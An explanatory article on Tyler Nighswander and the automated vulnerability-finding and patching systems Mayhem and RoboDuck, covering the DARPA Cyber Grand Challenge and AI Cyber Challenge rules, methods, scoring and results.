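# Tyler Nighswander on AI systems that find and patch software vulnerabilities

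## Nighswander's background and Mayhem's win in 2016

Tyler Nighswander is a security researcher at Theori, a company that tests software by attacking it as an intruder would. He has worked on two cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair security flaws in other software with no human help while they run. He was on the team behind Mayhem, which won the first contest between such systems in 2016, and he led Theori's entry, RoboDuck, to third place in a second contest in 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organized both contests. RoboDuck depends on language models, which Mayhem did not use.

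Nighswander took degrees in physics and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, then began a doctorate in quantum computing but soon left it for the company developing Mayhem, according to *講師介紹*, the lecturers' page of AIS3, a summer school in Taiwan. As an undergraduate he was one of the first members of the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), according to USENIX's *Tyler Nighswander*. PPP plays capture the flag (CTF), a contest in which teams find and exploit flaws in prepared software. He captained the team to its first win at DEF CON, the hacker conference that hosts the best-known CTF. In an interview for DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), he counted eight PPP wins there. Later descriptions give nine, probably because PPP won again that August, after he spoke. *INI Students and Alumni Propel Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team* (Cunningham and Lybrand, 2025) counts that win as the ninth. Some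 descriptions also call Nighswander Theori's co-founder and chief technology officer. However, the chief technology officer is Andrew Wesie, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Theori presents Brian Pak as co-founder and chief executive, so "researcher" is the safer word for Nighswander.

### Finding a flaw by machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. Suppose a server accepts messages made up of the four letters NAME, one byte giving the length of a name, and the name itself. The programmer set aside 16 bytes of memory for the name, but the server copies in as many bytes as the message specifies, without checking that the number is at most 16. If a message specifies 40 bytes, the server writes 24 of them past the end of that space, over whatever it kept there. The overwritten data often includes the address of the next instruction to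 run, and then the sender can choose what the server does next.

Such a message is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. A PoV that also gives the sender control is called an exploit. The patch here adds one line that rejects any length above 16.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. A fuzzer would rarely get past the opening word, since four random bytes match it about once in 4.3 billion tries. Once past it, the fuzzer would hit the flaw almost at once, because 239 of the 256 possible length values are too large. Symbolic execution treats the input bytes as unknowns. At each branch in the program, it records the condition for going one way or the other, and a solver then finds an input that meets all the conditions on the chosen path (here, that the first four bytes spell NAME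 and the fifth exceeds 16). But every branch can double the number of paths, and a large program has far too many to follow. Static analysis, which searches code without running it, could flag the unchecked copy as suspicious, but a warning does not show that an outsider can reach it.

The example resembles the programs used in the 2016 contest. Dustin Fraze wrote one of them, a gambling parlor that stores dice rolls in a fixed-size array. Playing more than 16 rounds corrupts the program's memory.

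### The rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) ran from 2014 to 2016 and drew more than 100 registrations. In a qualifying event, the systems had 24 hours to work on 131 unfamiliar programs, and seven advanced to the final. The finalists competed for more than eight hours in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, on a stage with no outside network connection. DARPA paid the top three $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016).

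Every program was written for the contest, and the systems received only the compiled version, not the source code. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had made for the purpose. A guest on Vamosi's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, produced by ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem, explained that this kept anyone from winning with an existing tool. The podcast introduces the guest only as Tyler, a captain of PPP and a member of the Mayhem team, so the guest is almost certainly Nighswander.

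The organizers explained the scoring two years later. In each of 96 rounds, as Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, set out, a system earned for each program it was defending

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program failed its functional tests or used over 5 percent more time or memory than the original. Security was 2, or 1 if any rival's PoV worked against the program in that round. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system's own PoV worked against. A perfect round on one program was worth 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, which the scoreboard showed as 400 points.

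A crash alone had counted as a PoV in the qualifier, but the final required one of two results. A system could crash the target with two of the processor's registers, one of them the pointer to the next instruction, holding values agreed in advance, which represented taking over a remote machine. Or it could read four consecutive bytes from a protected page of memory, which represented stealing a secret.

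A patched program scored nothing for one round, and rivals received a copy of the new version, which they could search for flaws. For a system with no working attack of its own, a program that nobody attacked scored 200 points a round, so patching it lost 200 points that were never recovered. A program under constant attack scored 100 a round. A sound patch lost those 100 points in the round of replacement, recovered them in the next and gained 100 in every round after that. The best policy was to patch only the programs that rivals could break, but no system could know for certain which ones those were.

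### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem predates the contest. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, described the original Carnegie Mellon system, which searched compiled programs and attached a working exploit to each bug it reported. Its authors included David Brumley, who went on to head ForAllSecure, but not Nighswander. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) reported that his group used Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs and 250 exploits that opened a command shell, at $21 per exploit.

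Nighswander recalled that the team adapted this research code for the contest and wrote much more, spending perhaps 80 percent of its time on the project for two years. *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues, 2018) has seven authors, including Nighswander, Brumley, team captain Alex Rebert and Ned Williamson. The author list doesn't show who did what, so Nighswander's share of the system is hard to separate from the others'.

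Mayhem first translated a program's machine code into a form that other tools could analyze. It then ran symbolic execution and fuzzing side by side and passed results between them. Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67 percent of the bugs and symbolic execution for 33 percent, but Brumley cautioned that these figures don't show how the two worked together. Often the symbolic executor reached a promising part of the code and handed over to the fuzzer, which found the flaw. In the invented server, the symbolic executor would supply the word NAME and the fuzzer would try different lengths. Mayhem also searched around each crash, on the theory that one bug often has another nearby. A further stage, which Williamson worked on, turned the findings into exploits.

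To defend each program, Mayhem prepared several patches. Some added general protections to the whole program, whether or not Mayhem had found a bug in it, and others added a safety check where there was a known flaw. When Mayhem received a program, it generated tests, which it later ran on each patched version to measure lost function and speed. If a patch slowed the program by more than about 5 percent, keeping the flawed original could be better.

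Deciding when to deploy a patch meant guessing what the other six systems had found. Rebert told Vamosi that the team used indirect signs. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds, rivals would probably find it too, so it was time to patch. The game also reported when a defended program crashed, which hinted that a rival was close to exploiting it. When Mayhem could crash a rival's program but not take it over, it sent the crashing input anyway, to try to provoke the rival into patching and losing a round.

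### The final, and a machine that stopped playing

Partway through the final, Nighswander and his teammates noticed that Mayhem had sent no network traffic for a round. This alarmed them because Mayhem always sent something, if only to confuse its opponents. It sent nothing in the next rounds either. The team asked DARPA for permission to reboot, and DARPA refused. Mike Walker, who ran the program, found no fault in the hardware or the game's own systems, and under the rule of full autonomy, "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail." The team handed out its T-shirts and assumed it had lost.

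Mayhem won by about 8,000 points. In *The Only Winning Move*, the security researcher fuzyll (2016) analyzed the data DARPA released and calculated what a system that did nothing would have scored.

| System | Team | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| *Hypothetical idle system* | | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
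| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

By one estimate, five of the seven finalists did worse than an idle system that never patched or attacked would have done. The estimate assumes that any attack that worked on one finalist would have worked on the idle system, and it leaves out attacks that failed only because every finalist had already patched.

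The round-by-round scores also show how Mayhem could stall and still win. It built a lead of about 11,900 points over the idle system in the first 40 rounds. Over the other 56 it scored some 400 points fewer than the idle system would have, and from round 71 its score matched the idle one exactly in every round but the last. Rebert conceded that the scoring helped, since few exploits were being used by then and leaving programs unpatched had become a good strategy.

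The team never established the cause. Nighswander's best guesses were a failing disk in the main database machine and a growing backlog, with Mayhem sending answers for rounds that had already closed. Nobody had kept detailed logs, because the event would happen only once. Williamson thought the fault appeared only after many hours of play, and the team had never rehearsed for that long.

### Last place among humans

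The DEF CON organizers had adapted that year's CTF to the CGC format so that the winner could enter, and Mayhem began playing human teams the next day. Nighswander played against it on PPP. Walker had predicted that anything but last place would be shocking, and Mayhem did finish last of 15, with 72,047 points to PPP's 113,555. LegitBS (2016), which ran the game, wrote that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during play.

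Mayhem's last-place finish is an imperfect measure of machine against human. In a second episode of Vamosi's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, Nighswander first cited the contest's difficulty. It had at most a dozen programs, all very hard, whereas the CGC final had many easy and medium ones. The organizers had also had to rebuild the game's infrastructure separately, and their version swapped sender and receiver in the records of network traffic. A human team could notice the mistake and correct the records, but Mayhem could not use them until Rebert spent a night of the contest correcting for it. With that help, Mayhem found several more crashes.

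Mayhem did produce one exploit that impressed its opponents. PPP had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte where it did not belong, but judged it too awkward to be of much use. Mayhem used the zero to alter the last byte of a stored address. The program then restored the wrong values from memory, which gave Mayhem a second way to attack it. ForAllSecure's write-up, Security Boulevard's *Case Study* (2016), describes what appears to be the same attack and adds that the challenge's author had not intended that bug. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches. Nighswander knew that they did not contain the back doors that human teams were known to hide in theirs.

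### What the small programs could not test

The contest programs were tiny compared with real software, and each contained at least one flaw that its author had planted. They needed no outside libraries and ran on a precisely specified platform. In *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), Theori's team listed these features as advantages of the 2016 format over DARPA's next contest, which used large open-source projects. Even so, the seven finalists together proved flaws in only 20 of the final's 82 programs.

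The evidence on patching is weaker still. In the qualifier, the organizers attacked every patched program with their own PoVs, and a system that stopped none of them scored zero on that program. In the final, they relied on competitors to attack, so the patches for most programs were never tested. Price and colleagues also admit that their penalties for slow or bulky patches failed to force precise repairs. They had padded the tiny programs with an unused document and a pointless calculation to make them less sensitive to small changes. Teams found that they could remove both and use the space and time saved for general hardening, which can block an attack without anyone understanding the flaw.

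The final included reconstructions of two famous flaws, the Heartbleed bug and the one exploited by the SQL Slammer worm of 2003. Six of the seven systems patched each within minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, though only one produced a PoV for Heartbleed. This is good evidence that the methods could handle the pattern of a real bug, but much weaker evidence that they could have found Heartbleed in the full software, where it went undiscovered for more than two years.

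Both kinds of PoV also involved memory, either corrupting it or reading from it. The final's scoring therefore couldn't directly reward a system for finding a logic flaw that involved no memory error, such as a website showing one customer another's invoices. Brumley acknowledged that Mayhem could look only for the classes of flaw its programmers had taught it to recognize, while people keep inventing new ones.

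## RoboDuck in the 2024 semifinal

In 2023 DARPA returned to the problem with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest between cyber reasoning systems. This time the targets were open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on such projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. Andrew Carney, the program manager, said on DARPA's podcast that plenty of work already went into finding flaws automatically, and that the gap was in writing patches. DARPA also wanted to learn what general-purpose language models could add, so it let the teams use models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

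Mayhem and its rivals had worked on small compiled programs. In the AIxCC semifinal, the systems received source code, in repositories of up to a gigabyte. DARPA (2024) based the targets on five projects. Three were in the programming language C: the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the web server Nginx and the database SQLite3. Two were in Java: Jenkins, which automates the building and testing of software, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from files. Source code contains information that is lost in compiling, but Theori pointed out that an input to software this large may have to pass through network code, a file system or even another application before it reaches the flaw. The systems also no longer attacked one another. Each analyzed the same targets separately, and the organizers scored the results.

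### What counted as a finding

DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) sets out the rules. Each repository began with one large commit (a recorded set of changes to the code) that contained most of the project, followed by a series of smaller ones. Some of the smaller commits were harmless and others introduced a flaw, with at most one planted per commit. Only flaws from these later commits counted. Fewer than a third of the planted flaws could be based on existing ones, which limited how far a model could rely on having read about them.

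To score for a flaw, a system had to submit three things:

- an input that triggered it through one of the supplied harnesses, small programs that feed test data to part of the software;
- the commit that introduced it;
- the sanitizer that the input would set off.

A sanitizer is a check that runs alongside the program and reports forbidden behavior, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory. The Java sanitizers also covered some flaws that could not directly earn points in the 2016 final, such as command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a command. A logic flaw that triggered no sanitizer still earned no points.

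It was easier for a system to identify the commit that introduced a bug once it had an input that triggered the bug. The system built by Team Atlanta, a rival group led from Georgia Tech, ran the input on earlier versions of the code, halving the range of versions each time until it found the one where the crash first appeared.

A system could submit a patch only for a flaw that the organizers' server had already accepted. The server reported whether the patch applied and the project still compiled, but not whether the flaw was gone. The organizers then ran tests the system had never seen. They also banned sweeping defenses. If a program released the same piece of memory twice, for example, a system could not fix this by deleting every instruction that released memory. This ruled out much of the general hardening that had worked in 2016.

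The guide defined the ranking score as

team score = diversity × accuracy × *f*(points for findings, points for patches)

Accuracy fell as a system submitted more invalid or duplicate findings and failed patches. Diversity rewarded breadth. If the contest held *N* classes of flaw, and a system found *F* of them and patched *P*,

diversity = 1 + log(1 + *F*) / (2 log(1 + *N*)) + log(1 + *P*) / (2 log(1 + *N*))

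With seven classes in total, a system that found three and patched one had a multiplier of 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.5, while one that found and patched all seven had a multiplier of 2. Because the bonus grew logarithmically, finding the first class added as much as going from three to seven.

For each target, a system had four hours, three computers and $100 to spend on language models. Each computer had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. The systems had no internet access beyond the models, and DARPA barred models that a team had trained or adapted itself. Team Atlanta therefore had to drop a plan to train a model on past bugs and their fixes.

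### A late entry by two employees

Teams could enter DARPA's competition through a funded track for small businesses or an unfunded open track. In March 2024, DARPA awarded seven small businesses $1 million each to develop their systems, according to Trail of Bits (2024), a security company that was one of the seven. Theori did not apply for this money because it thought too little information was available to write a proposal it believed in. It applied to the open track shortly before applications closed at the end of April, and DARPA accepted its draft in May. The deadline for finished systems was July 15. In the notes to its public release, Theori described the code as "(hastily) written in May to July of 2024."

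Theori assigned two employees, whom it called highly experienced but did not name. Nighswander was probably one of them, since Theori cited its staff's experience on the winning Cyber Grand Challenge team as a reason for entering, and he led the entry a year later. Tim may have been the other. CTF Radiooo introduced "returning guests Tyler and Tim from team Theori" in its notes to the podcast episode *Theori's AIxCC Final Submission* (2025), but this is only a hint because the episode concerns the later system.

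### Why a model could not read everything

The obvious way to use a language model would be to give it all the code and ask for the bugs. Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. The cheapest model in the semifinal was Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, at $0.25 per million tokens. Theori estimated that putting the whole Linux kernel through it once would cost about $130, which implies

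$130 ÷ $0.25 per million tokens = 520 million tokens

That was already $30 over the budget for the target, before the model had answered a question, written a test or repaired anything.

Time was an even tighter limit than money. DARPA allowed each system 100,000 Haiku tokens a minute, or 24 million in four hours. Those tokens would have cost only $6 and covered less than 5 percent of the kernel. Reading the rest at that rate would have taken more than three days.

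Team Atlanta put the kernel, the extreme case, at 20 million lines and Tika at about 200,000, so reading Tika once at the same rate would have cost little more than a dollar. For smaller projects, Theori's stronger objection was that models tend to perform worse as they are given more text. No model could take more than about 2 million tokens at once, and the version that could take that many was not available in the contest.

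Although only the later commits could contain a scoring flaw, Theori also decided against showing the model each commit by itself, because whether a change is safe often depends on code elsewhere. For example, a commit to the invented server might shrink the space for a name from 32 bytes to 16. The same change would be harmless if another file already rejected names longer than 16 bytes, but would create a flaw if that file still allowed 32.

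A model that recognized the flaw would still have needed an input that triggered it. DARPA's first example for the teams was CVE-2021-43267, a real kernel bug that closely resembles the one in the invented server. The kernel reserved space for an encryption key according to one length in a message, then copied the key according to another, without checking that the two agreed. A researcher had found the bug by searching the source code for a suspicious pattern. To trigger it, however, a system had to set up the right network protocol and then send a message with precisely chosen lengths. Team Atlanta concluded that requiring such an input discouraged using language models to find bugs, and it shifted its effort toward fuzzing, which produces a triggering input whenever it finds a crash.

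Theori also chose a hybrid, in which models made established methods more effective. It said a model in such a system could write starting inputs for a fuzzer, or a new harness aimed at one part of the code. The model could also edit a copy of the program to remove an obstacle that stops the fuzzer, such as the check for the word NAME in the invented server, and sort through the crashes afterward. Theori did not say how much each of these uses contributed to RoboDuck's results. The 2025 version relied far more on models and could produce a proof of vulnerability without any fuzzing, according to Theori (2025).

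### Patching, and running with nobody to help

Nighswander told DARPA's podcast that the team had been "pretty confident" from the start that it could solve planted problems. But making patching reliable was much harder than Theori expected.

Part of the trouble was deciding what a patch had to preserve. When a name is too long for the invented server, one patch could reject the message and another could cut the name to 16 bytes. Both stop the overflow, but the server behaves differently under each, and only one might pass a hidden test. RoboDuck checked that a patch compiled, that it passed the public tests and that the triggering input no longer worked, but it could not tell from those checks which behavior the hidden tests required. Team Atlanta submitted a patch that stopped the crash and passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones.

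The model also had to add its repair without damaging the existing code. It could run out of room if it rewrote an entire large file, but if it returned only a fragment, the system had to insert that fragment in the right place. Models often accidentally changed code they were supposed to repeat exactly, so a correct repair could come with an unrelated error a few lines away.

Theori suggested that robustness might matter most. Mayhem had stalled during the 2016 final, when its creators could not intervene, and RoboDuck's inputs were less predictable because it had to work with unfamiliar repositories and with models that sometimes made things up. The team wrote it in Python, which is quick to work in but doesn't catch some mistakes until the faulty line runs. Programmers often make software stop at the first error so that someone can find and fix the cause. Nobody could do that during the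 semifinal, so stopping would have wasted the remaining hours. Theori instead had each part return the most useful result it could and carry on. It also kept the design simple and audited its own code as it would a client's, looking for anything that could halt the whole system.

### Seven finalists and a claim to first place

The semifinal cut 42 teams to seven, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). DARPA said it had tested nearly 40 systems, and Trail of Bits (2024) put the number at 39, so a few teams probably never submitted a working one. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON in August 2024 and awarded $2 million to each finalist, including Theori.

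Together the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them, 11 in C and four in Java. They also found one real bug in SQLite3. Team Atlanta, which had put most of its work into the kernel, had the impression that no system had worked properly there, but DARPA reported that the systems found flaws in all five projects and successfully patched flaws in four. DARPA set a low bar for reaching the final, requiring each team to find flaws in more than one class.

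Theori says RoboDuck finished first, with the most achievements and the largest number of distinct bug classes. Achievements were badges that teams earned during the contest. Team Atlanta counted six achievements of its own, five for discoveries and one for a patch.

DARPA's results do not establish that RoboDuck placed first. The announcement lists the seven finalists alphabetically, with no scores, and so does the page showing which classes of flaw each team found and patched. Under the rules, rank depended on the team score, which did not count badges and fell with failed submissions, so the team with the most badges may not have had the highest score. Breadth across classes is better evidence for Theori because it raised the diversity multiplier, but it was only one part of the calculation. A member of another finalist team, 42-b3yond-6ug, wrote that the team "did win" the semifinal (lkmidas,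 2025), though this may mean only that it qualified. It is safer to say that RoboDuck reached the final and, by Theori's count, led in badges and classes.

Zhang and colleagues, drawing on the organizers' own reflections, later identified a flaw in the semifinal's rules. A system had to supply its own proof of vulnerability before it could submit a patch, which put systems that were good at patching but weak at finding vulnerabilities at a disadvantage. In the kernel example, a system might have detected the mismatched lengths and written the missing check, but it would have earned nothing without a message that triggered the bug. The rule fitted poorly with Carney's main aim of improving patches.

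Theori, which audits code for clients, liked that the requirement spared analysts from chasing false alarms. It also gave RoboDuck a ready-made test for every patch. But because of the requirement, the 15 patches may understate how well the systems could repair a flaw that someone else had already demonstrated. For the final, DARPA changed the rule and tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team.

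## RoboDuck in the 2025 final

DARPA gave each of the seven finalists $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models to spread over 53 challenges. The model budget came to about $940 per challenge, compared with $100 per target in the semifinal a year earlier. The scored round opened on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours, during which no team could touch its system.

The challenges came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, which supplies harnesses and build instructions. Five challenges had no harness and earned no points. The other 48 covered 24 projects in C and Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, according to Zhang and colleagues. In 16 of these challenges, a system had 12 hours to search the whole project. In the other 32, it had six hours to find flaws that one set of changes had introduced or exposed.

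DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four ways to earn points:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| PoV | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| Verdict on a SARIF report (a static-analysis warning, which might be false) | 1 |
| Bundle (a statement of which PoV, patch and SARIF report concern the same flaw) | 7 |

PoVs, patches and verdicts lost value as time passed:

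points = maximum × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

A patch submitted three hours into a 12-hour search therefore earned 6 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 5.25 points. A bundle that correctly paired a PoV with a patch earned half their combined value, and a matching SARIF report added as many as three points. A wrong pairing made the bundle's value negative. Without a SARIF report, a system could earn at most 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points from one flaw.

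DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of submissions that counted as accurate. The formula forgives occasional errors and punishes frequent ones. A system lost almost nothing at 90 percent accuracy, 6 percent of its points at 50 percent and 41 percent at 20 percent.

### Collecting and filtering candidate bugs

Theori's team knew fuzzing well, partly from Mayhem, but it built RoboDuck around language models and kept fuzzing and static analysis as backup. Theori said it chose this design because it was the most exciting way to build the system, because the system would improve without extra work as models improved, and because LLM agents, which are models that call tools in a loop and act on the results, already looked promising for security work in 2023. A single contest could not test whether RoboDuck would improve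 as models did.

RoboDuck first collected candidate bugs. One source was Infer, a static analyzer from Meta that tracks values between functions and generally issues a warning when it cannot prove an operation safe. Theori estimated that around 99.9 percent of these warnings were false positives. Infer also has to monitor a project's compilation, which proved harder for Java, and Theori used it only for C.

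RoboDuck also used language models to read the code. Running agents on whole projects would have cost too much, so it showed a model one piece of code at a time and asked once for bugs in each. It used two models and two sizes of piece, either a single function or several related files. The larger pieces could include checks made elsewhere in the code. When a challenge concerned a set of changes, two agents examined the changes in parallel. One saw all of them, and the other saw a version with code that was probably irrelevant removed.

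Meanwhile, fuzzers ran on the supplied harnesses. When they got stuck, an agent looked for large areas of code that no input had reached and wrote inputs to reach them. RoboDuck grouped the resulting crashes, and another agent wrote a bug report for each group so that the crashes and the static warnings could go in one list.

To filter the static warnings, RoboDuck asked a model whether each one was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. It used the probability the model gave to each word instead of the answer itself. Suppose the model gives "likely" a 45 percent chance for one report and 2 percent for another. Its answer to both would be "unlikely," but the probabilities rank the 45 percent report well ahead. This cost about $0.001 per report. An agent then investigated up to the best-scoring fifth, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, the costs would be

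- scoring all of them: 10,000 × $0.001 = $10
- investigating the top 2,000: 2,000 × $0.50 = $1,000

The total is $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating every report. The saving is worthwhile only if the ranking is good. If all 10,000 reports came from Infer, about ten would be real, and a random ranking would keep only two of them.

### Writing proofs and patches

Reports that survived the filter went to an agent that wrote PoVs. Triggering a flaw also required correctly formatted input, which RoboDuck handled separately. For each harness, an agent wrote an input encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values into the bytes the harness expects. An encoder for the invented server would take a length and a name and put the word NAME in front of them. The agent could test the encoder by sending a recognizable name and pausing the program to see whether the name had reached the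 right variable. RoboDuck then reused the encoder for every attempt on that harness, so the agent writing the PoV only had to choose the values, such as a claimed length of 40.

Three PoV writers worked on each bug in parallel, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. They could not read the source code but could ask questions of an agent that could. When one writer caused a crash, RoboDuck stopped the others. Running three at once cost more money but saved time, which was worth points. RoboDuck also passed the writers' inputs to the fuzzers, which sometimes turned one into a crash before the writers succeeded.

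Patching started at the same time as PoV writing. The patching agent returned only its changes, and an alignment routine worked out where they belonged and corrected small mismatches, which had troubled the team in 2024. Whenever a PoV for the bug arrived, RoboDuck ran it against the patch. If the patch failed, the agent started again with that PoV added to its tests. RoboDuck could also submit a patch with no PoV, but only after 45 minutes and only if its patches for proven bugs had been succeeding.

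A patch can pass such tests and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a PoV for each planted flaw and asked it to repair the flaw. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed the automatic checks. For example, some attempted repairs for an endless loop only capped the number of repetitions and left the cause in place.

### Was the design unique?

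Theori called RoboDuck unique among the finalists because it had a full pipeline for producing PoVs without fuzzing or symbolic execution. Later in the same post, it wrote that no other team had chosen to have models write PoVs directly. The second claim is wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the code of all seven systems, count five with PoV-writing agents: RoboDuck and the systems from Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. The first claim is doubtful too, since Fuzzing Brain's system also used models both to identify likely bugs and to write PoVs for them. Theori published the post on August 8, 2025, the day DARPA announced the results, when its rivals' code was only starting to become public.

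The designs differed in how much they relied on models. Zhang and colleagues call RoboDuck's architecture the most agentic of the seven. Team Atlanta combined many independent methods, including several fuzzers, symbolic execution and eight patching agents, so that one could succeed where another failed. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, said on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the team was skeptical of AI tools at first but ended up using models to strengthen fuzzing and symbolic execution.

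Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. Its system, Buttercup, left its PoV-writing agent to judge what might be vulnerable instead of compiling a list of candidate bugs. Buttercup avoided the most expensive reasoning models but still made more than 100,000 model requests, according to Trail of Bits (2025). It spent about $21,100 on models, while RoboDuck, which turned to models first, spent about $11,500.

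### How accuracy decided second place

Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, presented the scores. The spending figures below come from Zhang and colleagues.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 79.7 | 52.5 | 58.1 |
| Patches | 171.1 | 101.2 | 110.3 |
| SARIF verdicts | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Bundles | 136.4 | 65.3 | 53.6 |
| **Total before penalties** | 393.2 | 220.0 | 227.0 |
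| Accurate submissions | 91.3% | 89.3% | 44.4% |
| **Final score** | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Spending | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Points per $1,000 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Before penalties, Theori was seven points ahead of Trail of Bits. It then lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy, while Trail of Bits lost 0.6 and finished 8.7 points ahead. Halving Theori's penalty would have been roughly enough to put it second. DARPA paid $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third.

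Most of RoboDuck's trouble came from its patches. Only 31.7 percent of Theori's patches were accurate, compared with 79.2 percent for Trail of Bits and 83.8 percent for Team Atlanta. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, and suggested that RoboDuck had generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Under the rules, a working patch counted as inaccurate if it only repeated another patch's fix, so some of the patches counted as inaccurate may have worked.

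Unlike RoboDuck, four other finalists, including Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, worked out the smallest set of patches that would cover all their PoVs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published just before the results, described Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta as conservative about submitting patches. Those three teams had the highest overall accuracy.

Theori would have lost more points, 227.0 × (1 − 0.444)⁴ or about 21.6, if DARPA had applied the 44.4 percent rate to the whole score. DARPA instead applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so bad patches on one challenge could lower only that challenge's score.

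### The stall after the fourth phase

The organizers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third, and RoboDuck showed none after the fourth. According to Zhang and colleagues, the likely causes of the stalls were a cleanup fault and a project that needed about 1 terabyte of disk space.

The project was probably Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. A single build of its 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes, so roughly 50 builds would fill a terabyte. RoboDuck needed separate builds for debugging, measuring coverage, each sanitizer and each attempted patch. Theori had chosen to run it on a fixed set of machines, rather than one that grew with demand, because nobody could monitor the system during the round. This made costs predictable, but it may have left RoboDuck with no way to get more disk space.

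Theori wrote that the main failures it had to fix were in this supporting code, not in the overall approach. Before DARPA announced the results, Tyler and Tim had also talked on CTF Radiooo about the system's possible brittleness.

Theori would have finished behind Team Atlanta even without the stall. Only eight of the planted flaws appeared after the fourth phase. Full marks on all eight, with their SARIF reports, would have added about 110 points and still left RoboDuck some 70 points short of first place. RoboDuck missed second place by 8.7 points, less than it could have earned by finding, patching and bundling one more flaw. But Trail of Bits' system had stopped even earlier, so either team might have come second in a contest without stalls.

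### Java and value for money

RoboDuck earned 31.6 points for Java PoVs, the most of any system, compared with 29.7 for Fuzzing Brain and 27.0 for Team Atlanta. Java offers a fairer comparison than C because the organizers released all but one of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. But a bug kept Team Atlanta's system from working on any challenge based on Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents. POI contained seven of the 23 planted Java flaws, so Theori's lead over Team Atlanta may be due more to that bug than to better methods.

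Theori also scored the most points per dollar of the seven teams, and Carney gave it an award for spending the least per flaw patched. These results are weaker evidence of an efficient design than they seem, because spending did not affect a team's score and a team with money left had little reason to save it. Team Atlanta's system also kept working for three more phases than Theori's, and a stalled system incurs no further charges for model calls.

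### What the finalists found together

Carney announced that the seven systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA later corrected the number planted to 63, which Zhang and colleagues also use. The systems therefore found 86 percent of the planted flaws and patched 68 percent. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found, but 43 is 80 percent of 54.

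The counts of zero-days, real flaws that the organizers had not planted, differ. DARPA reported 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues list 25, with patches for 12. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA published its figures while it was still reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers, and the researchers later worked from the full contest database. They may have had more confirmed cases, or counted separately some crashes that DARPA had grouped together.

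### Did it help to put models first?

Zhang and colleagues ran a parallel fuzzer on the planted flaws to see how many fuzzing alone could find. They gave it 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours, used only harnesses that could reach a flaw, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs succeeded.

| | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Missed by fuzzing but found by a finalist |
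|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

These conditions were generous to the fuzzer, since a competing system had to choose among as many as 55 harnesses without knowing which ones mattered. The fuzzer still missed most of the Java flaws. Triggering many of them required a valid document in a complicated format, or text that would pass through several conversions before reaching the vulnerable code. A model can read the code and work out what such an input must look like. Of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found, 15 were in challenges that supplied a set of code changes indicating where to look.

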